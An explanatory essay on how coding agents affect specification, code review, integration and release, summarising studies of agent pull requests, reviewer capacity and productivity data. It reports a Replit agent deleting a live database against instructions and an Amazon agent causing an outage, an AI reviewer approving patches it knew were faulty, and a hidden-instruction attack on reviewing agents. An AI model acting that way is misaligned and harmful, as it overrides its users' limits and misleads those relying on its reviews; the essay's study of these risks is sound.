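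Proofs are also limited where a program interacts with something outside it. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) describes software that sends payments through a service called Finix. The developers had built an emulator to stand in for Finix during testing. The program and the emulator agreed on the response to a repeated payment request, but when the researchers sent such a request to Finix's own test system, the response lacked the field the program was looking for. A proof based on the emulator would have been valid, but it would not have shown that the program worked with the real service. User interfaces have a related problem, because no formal rule determines whether an accountant will understand a button.

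Some aspects of performance can be proved. For example, a specification can require that looking up one of *N* invoices takes at most 4·log₂(*N*) steps, which is about 80 steps for a million invoices. The customer's actual wait also depends on the network and server load, so Hickey's proposal adds measurements of speed and memory use to the proofs.

Hickey's approach is harder to apply to existing software, because it is meant for new projects and most old programs have no formal specification. Agents can infer one from the code, documentation and past issues, but a rule inferred from the code may turn an old bug into a requirement. Even a correct specification can become wrong when the world changes. If a new tax law requires another column in January, the proof of the old export remains valid even though the export no longer meets the law. An agent may be able to produce a new program and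 proof within hours, once somebody has noticed the law and worked out what the column should contain.

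## Code review: reading what the agent wrote

Reading a change can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, such as the export feature's faulty permission check. But a person has to spend time reading each line, and agents have made code easy to produce.

### What review is for

Michael Fagan turned code inspection into a formal procedure at IBM in 1976, with six stages from planning to follow-up. The procedure could take up to 3% of a project's total effort, according to *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026). Most teams now use a lighter version, in which colleagues comment on a pull request when they have time.

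Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied code review at Microsoft in 2013 and identified four goals: finding defects, enforcing standards, spreading knowledge of the system, and keeping the team aware of changes. Finding defects was a main motivation, but most comments concerned style, small improvements and the intent behind the code. Two years later, a paper on Microsoft's reviews was titled *Code reviews do not find bugs*, which is an exaggeration. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) cites an older classification in which 23% of the issues reviewers identified were functional faults and the rest affected maintainability.

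Approval also means that a second person has consented to the change, even if they found nothing wrong with it, so no single developer can alter how the company bills its customers.

### How much five people can read

Suppose five developers at the invoicing company each review code for two hours a day, at 300 lines an hour. Together they can read 3,000 lines a day, which is enough to cover everything if the company produces 2,500 lines a day, but only about 14% if agents raise output to 21,000.

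The reading rate is realistic. Tufano and colleagues had 29 developers review programs that averaged about 250 lines and contained planted faults. Without AI help, a review took 42 minutes on average, or roughly 360 lines an hour. At that pace, the developers found a median of only 50% of the planted faults. If the company's reviewers also catch half the defects in the code they read, and defects are spread evenly, the share of all defects they catch falls from 50% to 7%.

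Reading all 21,000 lines at the old rate would take 35 people. The original five would have to read 2,100 lines an hour, or one every 1.7 seconds. They would do better to read selectively. If the riskiest 14% of the code contains 60% of the serious defects, they can catch 30% of all serious defects by reading only that part, but somebody has to identify it without reading the rest.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites one practitioner whose weekly commits grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000, and another whose team had a backlog of pull requests because agents produced code faster than people could review it.

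Larger-scale data show reviewers giving less attention to each line of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level on pull requests with no detected AI use, and to 36% on those with detected use. Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers write about as many comments as before, or slightly more, on nearly three times as much code.

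The share of pull requests that got a formal human review barely changed. It stayed at about 80% for those without detected AI use. The exception was accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, usually with automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by 2026, although the decline was smaller among projects that stayed active throughout.

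### What happens to agents' pull requests

Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a public dataset from GitHub. Its subset of popular projects contains 33,596 agent pull requests from 2,807 repositories. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that the dataset doesn't distinguish agents working alone from those a developer directed.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of the agent-written pull requests they studied. Agents alone reviewed another 23%, and people visibly took part in the remaining 16%. These figures don't necessarily show neglect. In repositories that also had human-written pull requests, people visibly took part in 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans'. A maintainer can also read a change and merge it without leaving a comment.

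On agents' pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on pull requests written by people. A count of human comments on agents' pull requests therefore includes many instructions as well as evaluations.

Acceptance rates vary by project and agent. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted 11,048 closed agent pull requests in repositories with at least 500 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity), of which maintainers merged 61%. *Merged, Not Measured* compares agents, almost always Devin, with people in the same five repositories. The table shows that the gap in acceptance between agents and people arose at approval. Its last row comes from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a separate collection of GitHub projects.

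| Measure | Agents' pull requests | Humans' pull requests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 41% | 80% | *Merged, Not Measured* |
| Approved by a third party | 35% | 53% | *Merged, Not Measured* |
| Merged once approved | 95% | 96% | *Merged, Not Measured* |
| Examined only by the developer behind the change | 40% | 22% | Agarwal, Miller and colleagues |

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues also found that projects merged agents' pull requests several times faster than human ones. Findings differ on whether agents' changes are larger or smaller than people's. Projects merge larger agent changes less often, according to the research summary in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026).

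Evidence on whether scrutiny is rising or falling looks contradictory. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues report that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human pull requests. But Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' work in 2025 and found that they became more lenient. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42% and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half.

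Both findings can be true, because more changes may now get some human review while each reviewer puts less effort into it. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit under a growing workload, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But agents improved during 2025, and better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality that could separate the two explanations.

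Even the count of human reviews can mislead. In one project in *Merged, Not Measured*, 220 of 283 agent pull requests had a comment from a maintainer's account stating that "a crew of AI Agents" had written the review. For 162 of them, it was the only comment from anyone other than the author.

The consequences of light review are also uncertain. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agent pull requests that projects accepted or rejected without comment. For each agent, at least 93% caused no net change in the number of detected security vulnerabilities. Changes to security-related code are riskier. An automatic scanner found at least one new problem in 15.4% of the 675 agent pull requests in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026). Scanners look for known patterns, so neither study would have detected a permission check that implements the wrong rule.

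### The burden on maintainers

In an open-source project, a stranger can spend a few minutes having an agent write a change that takes a volunteer an hour to assess. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers about such low-effort contributions. In written answers, they discussed whether contributors disclose AI use, whether a person has checked the code, and who will maintain it after the merge.

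Bug bounties make the problem worse. They pay people who report security faults, which also gives people a reason to submit many machine-written guesses in the hope that one is right. The Register reported in January 2026 that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was ending its bounty to stop "AI slop". This removes the incentive to submit guesses, but it also ends payment for people who find real faults.

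Other policies limit what people have to read or make contributors answer for what they submit. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues collected examples from blog posts and Reddit threads about open-source and company projects. One rule requires a person to write any code that touches security or authentication, and a lead engineer to review it. Another bans "the AI did it" as an excuse. Some teams send routine changes through automatic checks and keep human approval for important ones. The researchers hypothesize that this shortens the review queue and that requiring a person to approve everything lengthens it, but they leave the testing to others.

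Maintainers can also stop responding. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* summarises a sample of rejected agent pull requests, most of which failed because of abandoned reviews, duplication, or failed builds or tests. Ignoring a pull request takes no effort, but it leaves a well-meaning contributor with no way to improve.

### How often people catch the defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Looks Fine to Me* by having 36 people with at least basic Python skills build six small functions with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks didn't catch, and the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functionality.

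Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. A reviewer's confidence is therefore little help to a manager deciding which approvals to trust.

Time spent on a task was a better indicator of whether participants resolved the fault. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 on those where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair. Programming skill also seemed to matter. The seven people who called themselves advanced resolved 57% of the faults, compared with 17% for the six beginners. Experience with coding agents made no detectable difference.

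After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and their success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Reviewers rarely get such feedback in ordinary work, where a missed defect may not be found until months later. Success rates also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the fault, so the 39% average is a poor estimate for any particular defect.

People are worse at finding a type of fault when nobody has asked them to look for it. In the 14 coding sessions in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two participants caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the AI's code took the user's identity from the incoming request instead of the secure login session, so anybody could edit anybody else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were any more security concerns.

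Labelling code as AI-written probably won't solve this. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code that was sometimes labelled as AI-written. They looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% when it was complex, but scanned it no more thoroughly. The study didn't measure how many faults the reviewers found.

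An AI label had no detectable effect on how 447 Microsoft engineers rated code or its author, according to *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026). Nearly all of the engineers used AI to write code. They rated the same code lower when the label gave its author a junior title. Some left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one.

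### How well AI reviewers do

Early AI reviewers were poor. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, 2025), GPT-4o correctly judged whether code was right only 68.5% of the time. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that GitHub's own review tool often missed serious vulnerabilities while commenting on style and spelling. These results are weak evidence of how well current models review code.

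The differences between human and AI reviews may last longer. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT suggested only 10% of the improvements that human reviewers had recommended for the same changes. About 40% of the additional problems it raised were meaningful. An AI reviewer that finds different problems is most useful alongside a human one.

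How a team combines human and AI review matters. Tufano and colleagues gave some developers a GPT-4 review to start from. These developers found a median of 50% of the planted faults, the same as those working alone, and took longer. They kept most of the AI's comments and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned. Even a complete list of the planted faults, which the developers believed an AI had written, saved no time because they had to check every item. The researchers recommend that people do their own review before seeing the AI's.

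Recent models can identify a defect and still approve the patch. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on plausible patches, some of them wrong. At high effort, the smallest model, Haiku, accepted 28 wrong patches, but in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. It may have decided that the original issue didn't require the affected behaviour. A company that uses only the verdict would miss these defects, so a person should at least see every approval that comes with a functional concern.

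Agents often miss errors in their own earlier work. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to a program in stages, and after a failed stage they missed the earlier error 94.9% of the time. Their own tests also became less reliable, with 76% of passing tests giving false reassurance after a failed stage, compared with 29% after a successful one. An agent that continues from its own faulty code is therefore a poor substitute for a separate reviewer.

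### The case for ending human review

Monperrus argues that agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes. One agent would review what another wrote, and people would step in when the reviewing agent was uncertain or the change exceeded a set level of risk. People would still approve novel architecture, high-risk changes and code that a named person must legally answer for. At the invoicing company, that might mean a person approves changes to the permission rule but never sees the file writer's code.

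The criticism of current practice is persuasive. A person who has to approve more code than they can read will approve most of it because it looks right and the tests pass. Whether agents can take over review depends on which of its purposes one considers.

Enforcing standards is the easiest to hand over. Automatic tools already check formatting, and agents can extend this to naming and documentation.

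Monperrus points out that an agent looking for defects can read the whole file, its tests and its history, and be equally thorough at any hour. As with agent-written tests, the main objection is that the reviewing agent may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code. Monperrus's answer is to require several different models to agree. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of defects. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 4%. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a misunderstanding they share, both will miss about 11%, and adding more reviewers with the same misunderstanding can't bring this below 10%.

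The plan also relies on agents signalling when they need help. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that agents rarely signalled uncertainty and that users typically discovered errors only by inspecting the output. Monperrus suggests training reviewing agents to abstain when unsure, which would help with uncertain cases but not with confident mistakes.

Spreading knowledge is harder to automate. Agents can explain any change on request, and Monperrus expects these explanations to be better than a busy colleague's comments. But an explanation helps only if someone reads and understands it. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people built a web feature either with an agent or with a chatbot that left the coding to them. The agent users were later better at extending their code without an agent, but they did worse once the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the first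 version. Their advantage seems to have come from starting with better code rather than from understanding it.

Of 21 developers experienced with agents who were surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 12 worried about losing their understanding of the code and 13 about subtle bugs passing review. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to an independent examiner without AI help. Any release that depends on research its team can't explain would have to wait. No AI company has tried such audits yet. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

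Agarwal, Miller and colleagues describe how the loss could compound. Shallow reviews leave developers with a weaker understanding of the system, which makes their next reviews shallower. Their theory is based on what practitioners write rather than on measurements, but it describes a harm that wouldn't show up in a comparison of defects found this month. Monperrus accepts that informal conversation between colleagues would decline and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it. He lists team awareness as another goal that agents can meet, but gives no separate argument for it.

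Consent can't be delegated in the same way, however good the reviewing agent is. If a developer directs the agent that writes a change and also chooses the agent that reviews it, one person controls the outcome. That person could hide an instruction in the code telling the reviewing agent to approve the change, and Monperrus acknowledges that there is no complete defence against this attack.

The company could put a second person in charge of the reviewing agent and its instructions. That person would be agreeing to a general policy, such as letting agents approve routine changes to the export feature. If the reviewing agent then treated removing an ownership check as routine, customers could download each other's invoices even though no second person had agreed to that change.

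## Integration and release: turning changes into working software

After a reviewer approves the export feature, someone still has to integrate it with the rest of the product and release it before customers can use it. Operation follows, which means keeping the software running, watching how it behaves and responding when it fails.

### From approval to use

Version-control software merges two branches automatically if they change different lines. If both change the same line, it reports a conflict, and someone has to choose one version or combine them. The more dangerous conflicts produce no warning. Suppose a colleague changes the database to store amounts in cents while the export branch still treats them as euros. The branches share no lines and each passes its own tests, but the merged program shows accountants invoice amounts that are a hundred times too large. To catch this, someone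 has to test the merged program as well as the two branches.

People also judge a change's side effects. The export reads the same database that customers use to write invoices, so a few large exports at the end of the month could slow invoicing for everybody. Nothing in the export's code looks wrong, so the person who approves the merge has to know what else uses the database and when customers are busiest.

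When to release is partly a business decision. The company may hold back the export until a tax deadline has passed, or until support staff can answer questions about it. Many teams install new code with the feature switched off, turn it on for perhaps 1% of customers, and wait before going further. Somebody has to decide what would justify stopping the rollout.

If the feature fails, the person on call can switch it off, restore the previous version or repair the new one. Restoring the previous version may take only minutes, but it doesn't bring back a file that has already gone to the wrong accountant. Switching off exports on the last day of the month protects the database but leaves some customers without a file they need that day.

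### Measuring the path from code to releases

Demirer and colleagues measured how much of AI's effect on code writing carries through to these later stages. They combined public GitHub activity with confidential Copilot usage records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. They identified users of other companies' agents from traces in public projects, such as a configuration file that Claude Code reads or a branch name that Codex creates.

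Developers tend to try new tools when they are busy, so in a simple before-and-after comparison, extra output from a busy period would look like an effect of the tool. The economists therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had made a pull request on the same date one year earlier and had been similarly active in the preceding weeks. They chose matches from a year earlier because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. They then compared each developer's weekly output with their own average before adoption. The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimentation is over.

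The table shows the estimated increases in the May 2026 version of the study. The last column adds the other three before rounding.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
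| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated | 30% |

The increases shrink at almost every step towards the user, with two exceptions. Autocomplete raised projects slightly more than pull requests, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Autonomous agents raised pull requests more than files or commits, because they open pull requests themselves. These agents couldn't publish a release, so the economists didn't estimate their separate effect on releases. The 20% increase for interactive agents includes any help autonomous agents gave people in releasing more, because that group includes people who used both.

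The combined figures use autocomplete estimates from people who adopted Copilot in 2022 and agent estimates from people who adopted agents in 2025, so they don't describe any particular developer. The percentages are also averages of individual changes, which gives occasional programmers a lot of weight. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined commits rise only 11%. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

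Results also differ between products. Claude Code's adopters made 29% more releases. Codex's adopters changed almost nine times as many lines as before, but their number of releases didn't measurably change. The economists can't tell whether the difference comes from the tools or from the people who chose them.

The same comparison for two tools without AI tests whether a busy spell could still explain the results. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine, was associated with a lasting 23% rise. Docker may itself make people more productive, so 23% is a cautious upper limit for the error from busy spells. The 109% for interactive agents is far above that limit. A busy spell also wouldn't explain why the effect of Claude Code jumped when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November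 2025.

Lines of code rose 741% while releases rose 20%, so the number of lines is a very poor guide to how much more software is delivered. Quartz (2026) concluded from these figures that the premise behind buying these tools, that more code means more delivered software, looks wrong. That goes too far, since a 20% rise in releases is still more delivered software.

### Why more code adds so little

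Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines material from the stage below with work done at that stage. Files need lines of code and someone to organise them, and a release needs finished changes and someone to put them together and publish them. If the material from below grows by a factor A while the work at the stage stays the same, the stage's output grows by the factor

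[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

θ (theta) measures how strongly a stage depends on the material it receives. If the material grows by 1%, output grows by about θ%. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra material can make up for a shortage of work at the stage. If σ is above 1, plenty of code can largely compensate for too little review. If σ is close to 0, the two are needed in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. ρ (rho) is just a more convenient form of σ.

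The economists estimated both values from the autocomplete data because autocomplete helps only with writing lines, so any gain at later stages must have come from that first stage. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which gives ρ = −3.

Interactive agents raised the number of lines 8.4-fold. If they did nothing else, the calculation for the next stage, files, would go as follows:

1. 8.4 to the power of −3 is about 0.0017.
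2. Multiplying by θ gives 0.0013.
3. Adding 1 − θ, which is 0.25, gives 0.2513.
4. Raising that to the power of −1/3 gives 1.58.

An 8.4-fold rise in code would therefore produce 58% more files. With unlimited code, the result of the first two steps falls to zero, and 0.25 to the power of −1/3 is 1.59, or 59% more files. Before rounding, the two increases differ by only about 0.3 percentage points. The limit depends heavily on θ. If θ were 0.5, a value assumed here rather than estimated, unlimited code would produce only 26% more files.

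The gain in files then becomes the new A for commits, and so on up to releases. The next table compares the calculated increases with the measured ones. For interactive agents, the calculation assumes that they help only with writing lines.

| Output | Autocomplete, calculated | Autocomplete, measured | Interactive agents, calculated | Interactive agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 54% | 51% | 58% | 187% |
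| Commits | 30% | 36% | 32% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% | 20% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 13% | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% | 9% | 20% |

The model's close fit to the autocomplete data is weak evidence for it, because the economists chose θ and σ to match those same five numbers. The more informative agent columns show that agents raised files, commits and pull requests about three times as much as the model predicts for a tool that only writes lines, so agents must also help with the work of those stages. In this model, even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10%, but the measured rise was twice that.

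The economists describe the model as highly stylised and don't claim to have identified how software is produced. It uses the same θ and σ at every stage, though organising lines into files is surely different from deciding that a version is ready for customers. The release figures are also imprecise. Allowing for sampling error, autocomplete's effect on releases could be from about 2% to 18%.

### If people can move their time

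The calculation assumes a fixed amount of human work at each later stage, which Demirer and colleagues call a significant simplification. A developer who no longer types code can use that time for testing and releasing software.

In July, METR (2026) examined how much more research value a researcher creates by producing eight times as much code. *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* estimates about 2.8 times as much, and finds that σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work, makes little difference. If σ is low, researchers shift time away from coding, so each remaining hour of coding must have sped up by far more than eightfold to produce eight times the code. If σ is high, they spend more hours coding, so the speedup per hour was smaller but worth more, and the two effects nearly cancel.

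Suppose coding once took half the working week, with θ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25. If people keep dividing their time the same way, eight times as much code raises total value by only 26%. If they can reallocate their time freely, coding shrinks to less than an hour of a 40-hour week, the time for everything else nearly doubles, and total value rises to about 2.5 times its old level.

In its calculation, METR assumes that every line of code is equally useful, which is optimistic when the volume grows eightfold. It also assumes that one person's spare time can go to whatever work is short of labor. In a company, a developer with spare time may not be allowed to approve their own change, and may not know the billing system well enough to judge when a release is safe. The developers in the GitHub data could also shift their time between tasks, yet those using interactive agents made only 20% more releases.

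Companies can make such shifts easier. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer recommends smaller teams, which need less coordination, and moving people towards merging, releasing and maintaining software. Demirer also suggests using AI to reduce the red tape around approvals. That would help where an approval is mostly paperwork, but a company that speeds up the judgment about side effects in the same way may just release more faults.

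### What a count of releases misses

Each release counts once, however much it contains. If the invoicing company publishes a version on the first of every month, agents could double the number of improvements in each version without changing the number of releases. Some of the shrinkage in the economists' table may therefore reflect fixed schedules and larger releases rather than people who can't keep up. Companies that sell software over the web may also install changes many times a day without publishing a numbered version on GitHub. The economists acknowledge that the quality of the released software would be a better measure of final output.

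The release estimates cover relatively few developers. A percentage change needs a starting figure above zero, so the economists had to leave out everyone who had made no release in the 11 weeks before adopting the tool, including nearly nine in ten of those who adopted agents. The estimates therefore exclude people who published their first program because an agent made it possible, although enabling such first releases may be one of the largest effects agents have.

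The data cover only public projects, so they mostly leave out private company software, where release approvals are probably stricter. According to Microsoft's internal records for November 2025, the public traces identified 24% of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent and captured 73% of those people's activity with it.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, fill part of that gap with records of 300 million events at 718 companies, including code changes, entries in the issue tracker Jira and calendar appointments. They compared companies that adopted AI at different times and found that coding assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but software output didn't rise to match. With agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments and more changes needed revision. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), which followed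 developers at one company for 28 months, describes the same shortage of review capacity. The similar result from private companies makes it less likely that the GitHub pattern is limited to hobby projects and volunteers.

Demirer and colleagues have no direct measure of quality either, and other research has produced mixed findings on it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* cites work that found AI-written code was produced faster at the expense of quality or added technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder). It also cites a controlled experiment in which developers could extend AI-assisted code as easily as other code. If agents improve quality, the number of releases understates their contribution. If they reduce it, some of the extra releases may only fix earlier ones.

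Low demand could also hold releases back. The invoicing company's customers may want an export button but not a new version every week, especially if each one moves the columns that the accountant's spreadsheet reads. In that case, the company would release no more often even if review and integration took no time. The number of releases could be the same whether the company lacks people or demand, but hiring more reviewers would help only if it lacks people. Chen and Stratton found longer reviews, which is evidence that people are at least part of the constraint.

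### More apps, but not more use

If demand matters, it should be visible where software meets its users. Demirer and colleagues collected monthly data on new programs from four marketplaces:

| Marketplace | New programs a month before agents spread | Most recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 from 2023 to early 2025 | About 100,000 in April 2026 |
| Google Play | About 42,000 in January 2025, after years of decline | About 60,000 in mid-2026 |
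| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 in 2023 | About 13,000 in mid-2026 |
| SourceForge | No acceleration | No acceleration |

The timing broadly fits the spread of coding agents, but the figures are totals for whole marketplaces, with no comparison group. Growth in Chrome extensions started in 2024, before agents were common. The economists suggest that autocomplete may already have been enough for such small programs. They think developers on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, may use AI less.

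In the Apple, Google and Chrome stores, the total use of each month's new programs in their first three months stayed flat or fell, as measured by downloads or, for Apple, by the number of ratings. The share of programs that had hardly any users grew. On the App Store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and on the Chrome Web Store the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

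Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps haven't noticeably benefited consumers, either through new hits or by giving people apps that suit them better. The claim about suitability is less certain. Suppose the number of new apps in a month doubles from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share with fewer than ten ratings rises from 79% to 86%. The number with at least ten ratings still grows, from 8,400 to 11,200. Since total ratings are flat, the same amount of use would be spread over more apps, and some people may have found one that suits them better. An app that someone has an agent build for a small club may also be very useful to its members without ever getting ten ratings.

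The economists can't tell why use stayed flat. Developers may be publishing apps that nobody has tested or polished enough, in which case human work would again be the bottleneck, one stage later. Or the apps may be as good as before but competing for limited attention and a limited number of top search rankings. Three months is also a short time for a business product such as invoicing software to find customers.

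### When a release goes wrong

Larger releases are riskier. Taken at face value, 2.8 times as many commits and 1.3 times as many releases mean that each release contains a little over twice as many commits. If a release used to contain ten commits, each with a 2% chance of causing a failure, about 18% of releases would have failed. With 22 commits, 36% would fail, and whoever investigates would have 22 possible causes to consider instead of ten. A company that used to make ten releases a year, with about two failures, would now make 13, of which almost five would fail.

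Agents could bring those numbers down by writing better code, since halving the risk per commit would return the failure rate to about 20%. The company could also release smaller batches more often, but someone has to decide when each release goes out and watch what happens.

DORA, a research programme at Google that surveys software teams, measures how fast teams deliver changes separately from instability, which covers failed releases and unplanned repairs. Its 2025 report associated greater use of AI with both faster delivery and more instability. A survey can't show that AI caused either. The survey also provides little information about who handles the failures. In DORA's *Survey Questions*, people rate how much they rely on AI for tasks that include writing specifications, reviewing code and debugging, but not merging, deploying or responding to an outage.

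In a widely reported incident in July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was building an application with it and had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the platform would keep development databases separate from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss.

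The other incident happened at Amazon. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an Amazon cloud service had been interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025, after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed user error, because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and said the same interruption could have happened with any other tool. It then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

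In both cases, the damage came from an action the agent took on a live system, so reading its code before a merge wouldn't have prevented it. Replit responded mainly by limiting what the agent could reach, which works even when nobody is watching. Amazon's rule requires a second person to understand what a change will do to a running service, and that person needs time to work this out before approving the change.

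## Why these tasks stay with people, and whether they will

A release manager at the invoicing company approves the export feature before it ships. The company may keep a person in that role because she is better than agents at judging releases, because she knows things about its customers that no agent can look up, or because somebody has to answer for the release if it goes wrong.

The reason a task stays with people determines what would have to change before an agent could take it over. If agents judge badly, a better model is enough. If agents lack knowledge, somebody has to write it down or let them question the people who have it. If somebody has to answer for the result, the task stays with a person until a law, a contract or a company rule changes, however good the model is.

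### Sorting the tasks

Most of the remaining tasks stay with people for more than one reason.

| Task | Agents do it worse | People hold unwritten knowledge | Someone must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | They ask too few questions | Main reason: what customers need, and rules nobody recorded | Where it sets policy, such as who may export records |
| Decomposition | Main reason: they break shared code and leave gaps between pieces | Which features will change together | Rarely |
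| Acceptance testing | Their tests can repeat their own mistakes | Main reason: what the accountant does with the file | Where a client must formally accept the work |
| Code review | Main reason for defects | Why the old code is the way it is | Main reason for a second person's consent |
| Release | They can misjudge effects on a live system | When customers are busiest | Main reason |

Decomposition is the task most likely to move to agents, because better models would remove most of the reasons people still do it, and customers don't ask who divided the code into modules. Better models help less with specification. In the experiments on incomplete requests, agents did far better with complete requirements than when they had to find out what was missing.

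Companies can make unwritten knowledge available to agents by writing it down. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (February 2026) describes an internal product that three engineers started in August 2025 without writing any code by hand. Agents couldn't use decisions that existed only in a chat thread or a colleague's memory, so the team put them in files stored with the code. This works only for decisions that somebody has made. If nobody at the invoicing company has considered whether a bookkeeper who works for two customers may export both sets of invoices, there is no decision to write down. Someone at the company must then make the decision or leave it to the agent.

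People can also keep a role after losing the knowledge that justifies it. This could happen to the release manager if cognitive debt builds up as InfoQ's *Comprehension as an Architectural Characteristic* describes.

Companies often require human review because they distrust agents, not because a law demands it. LeadDev's *Why AI isn’t writing most of your code (yet)* (2026), a survey of 400 engineers, found that 57% of organisations required people to review all AI-generated code. LeadDev links the requirement to distrust of AI, which 42% of respondents reported, and to concerns about security and accuracy. Companies that require review for this reason could drop it once they trust the models.

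Andrew Ambrosino, who works on Codex at OpenAI, told LeadDev that the uniquely human responsibilities involve "context, accountability, and taste". Context is largely unwritten knowledge, but taste is harder to classify. Paxton (2026), in *What Remains of Software Engineering*, defines it as determining what is good. He thinks agents struggle with it because reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind current models, needs clear objectives, which most real problems lack. If he is right, taste stays with people because agents are worse at it for now.

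Anthropic has some evidence that models are improving at a related skill, choosing what to do next in research. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken an unproductive direction, and asked models to propose a next step. A separate Claude, shown how the session ended, rated the model's proposal better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. The improvement between models is more informative than either percentage. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the percentages don't show that models have better judgment than researchers.

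### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, argue that people will keep most of these tasks. Both are computer scientists at Princeton. Their argument has five premises:

1. Software work consists of deciding what to build, executing the design and the code, and delivering a result that somebody has checked and answers for.
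2. AI compresses execution.
3. Deciding resists automation because it depends on users' needs, the market, the organisation's priorities and sometimes regulation. Once AI can make a decision, that decision no longer gives a company an advantage over its competitors, so people move on to harder ones.
4. Delivering resists automation because people must answer for what they ship. AI is too unreliable to ship unchecked, and if that changes, societies can still choose to keep people accountable.
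5. Deciding and answering both require a deep understanding of the code, the business and the environment, which takes people time to build.

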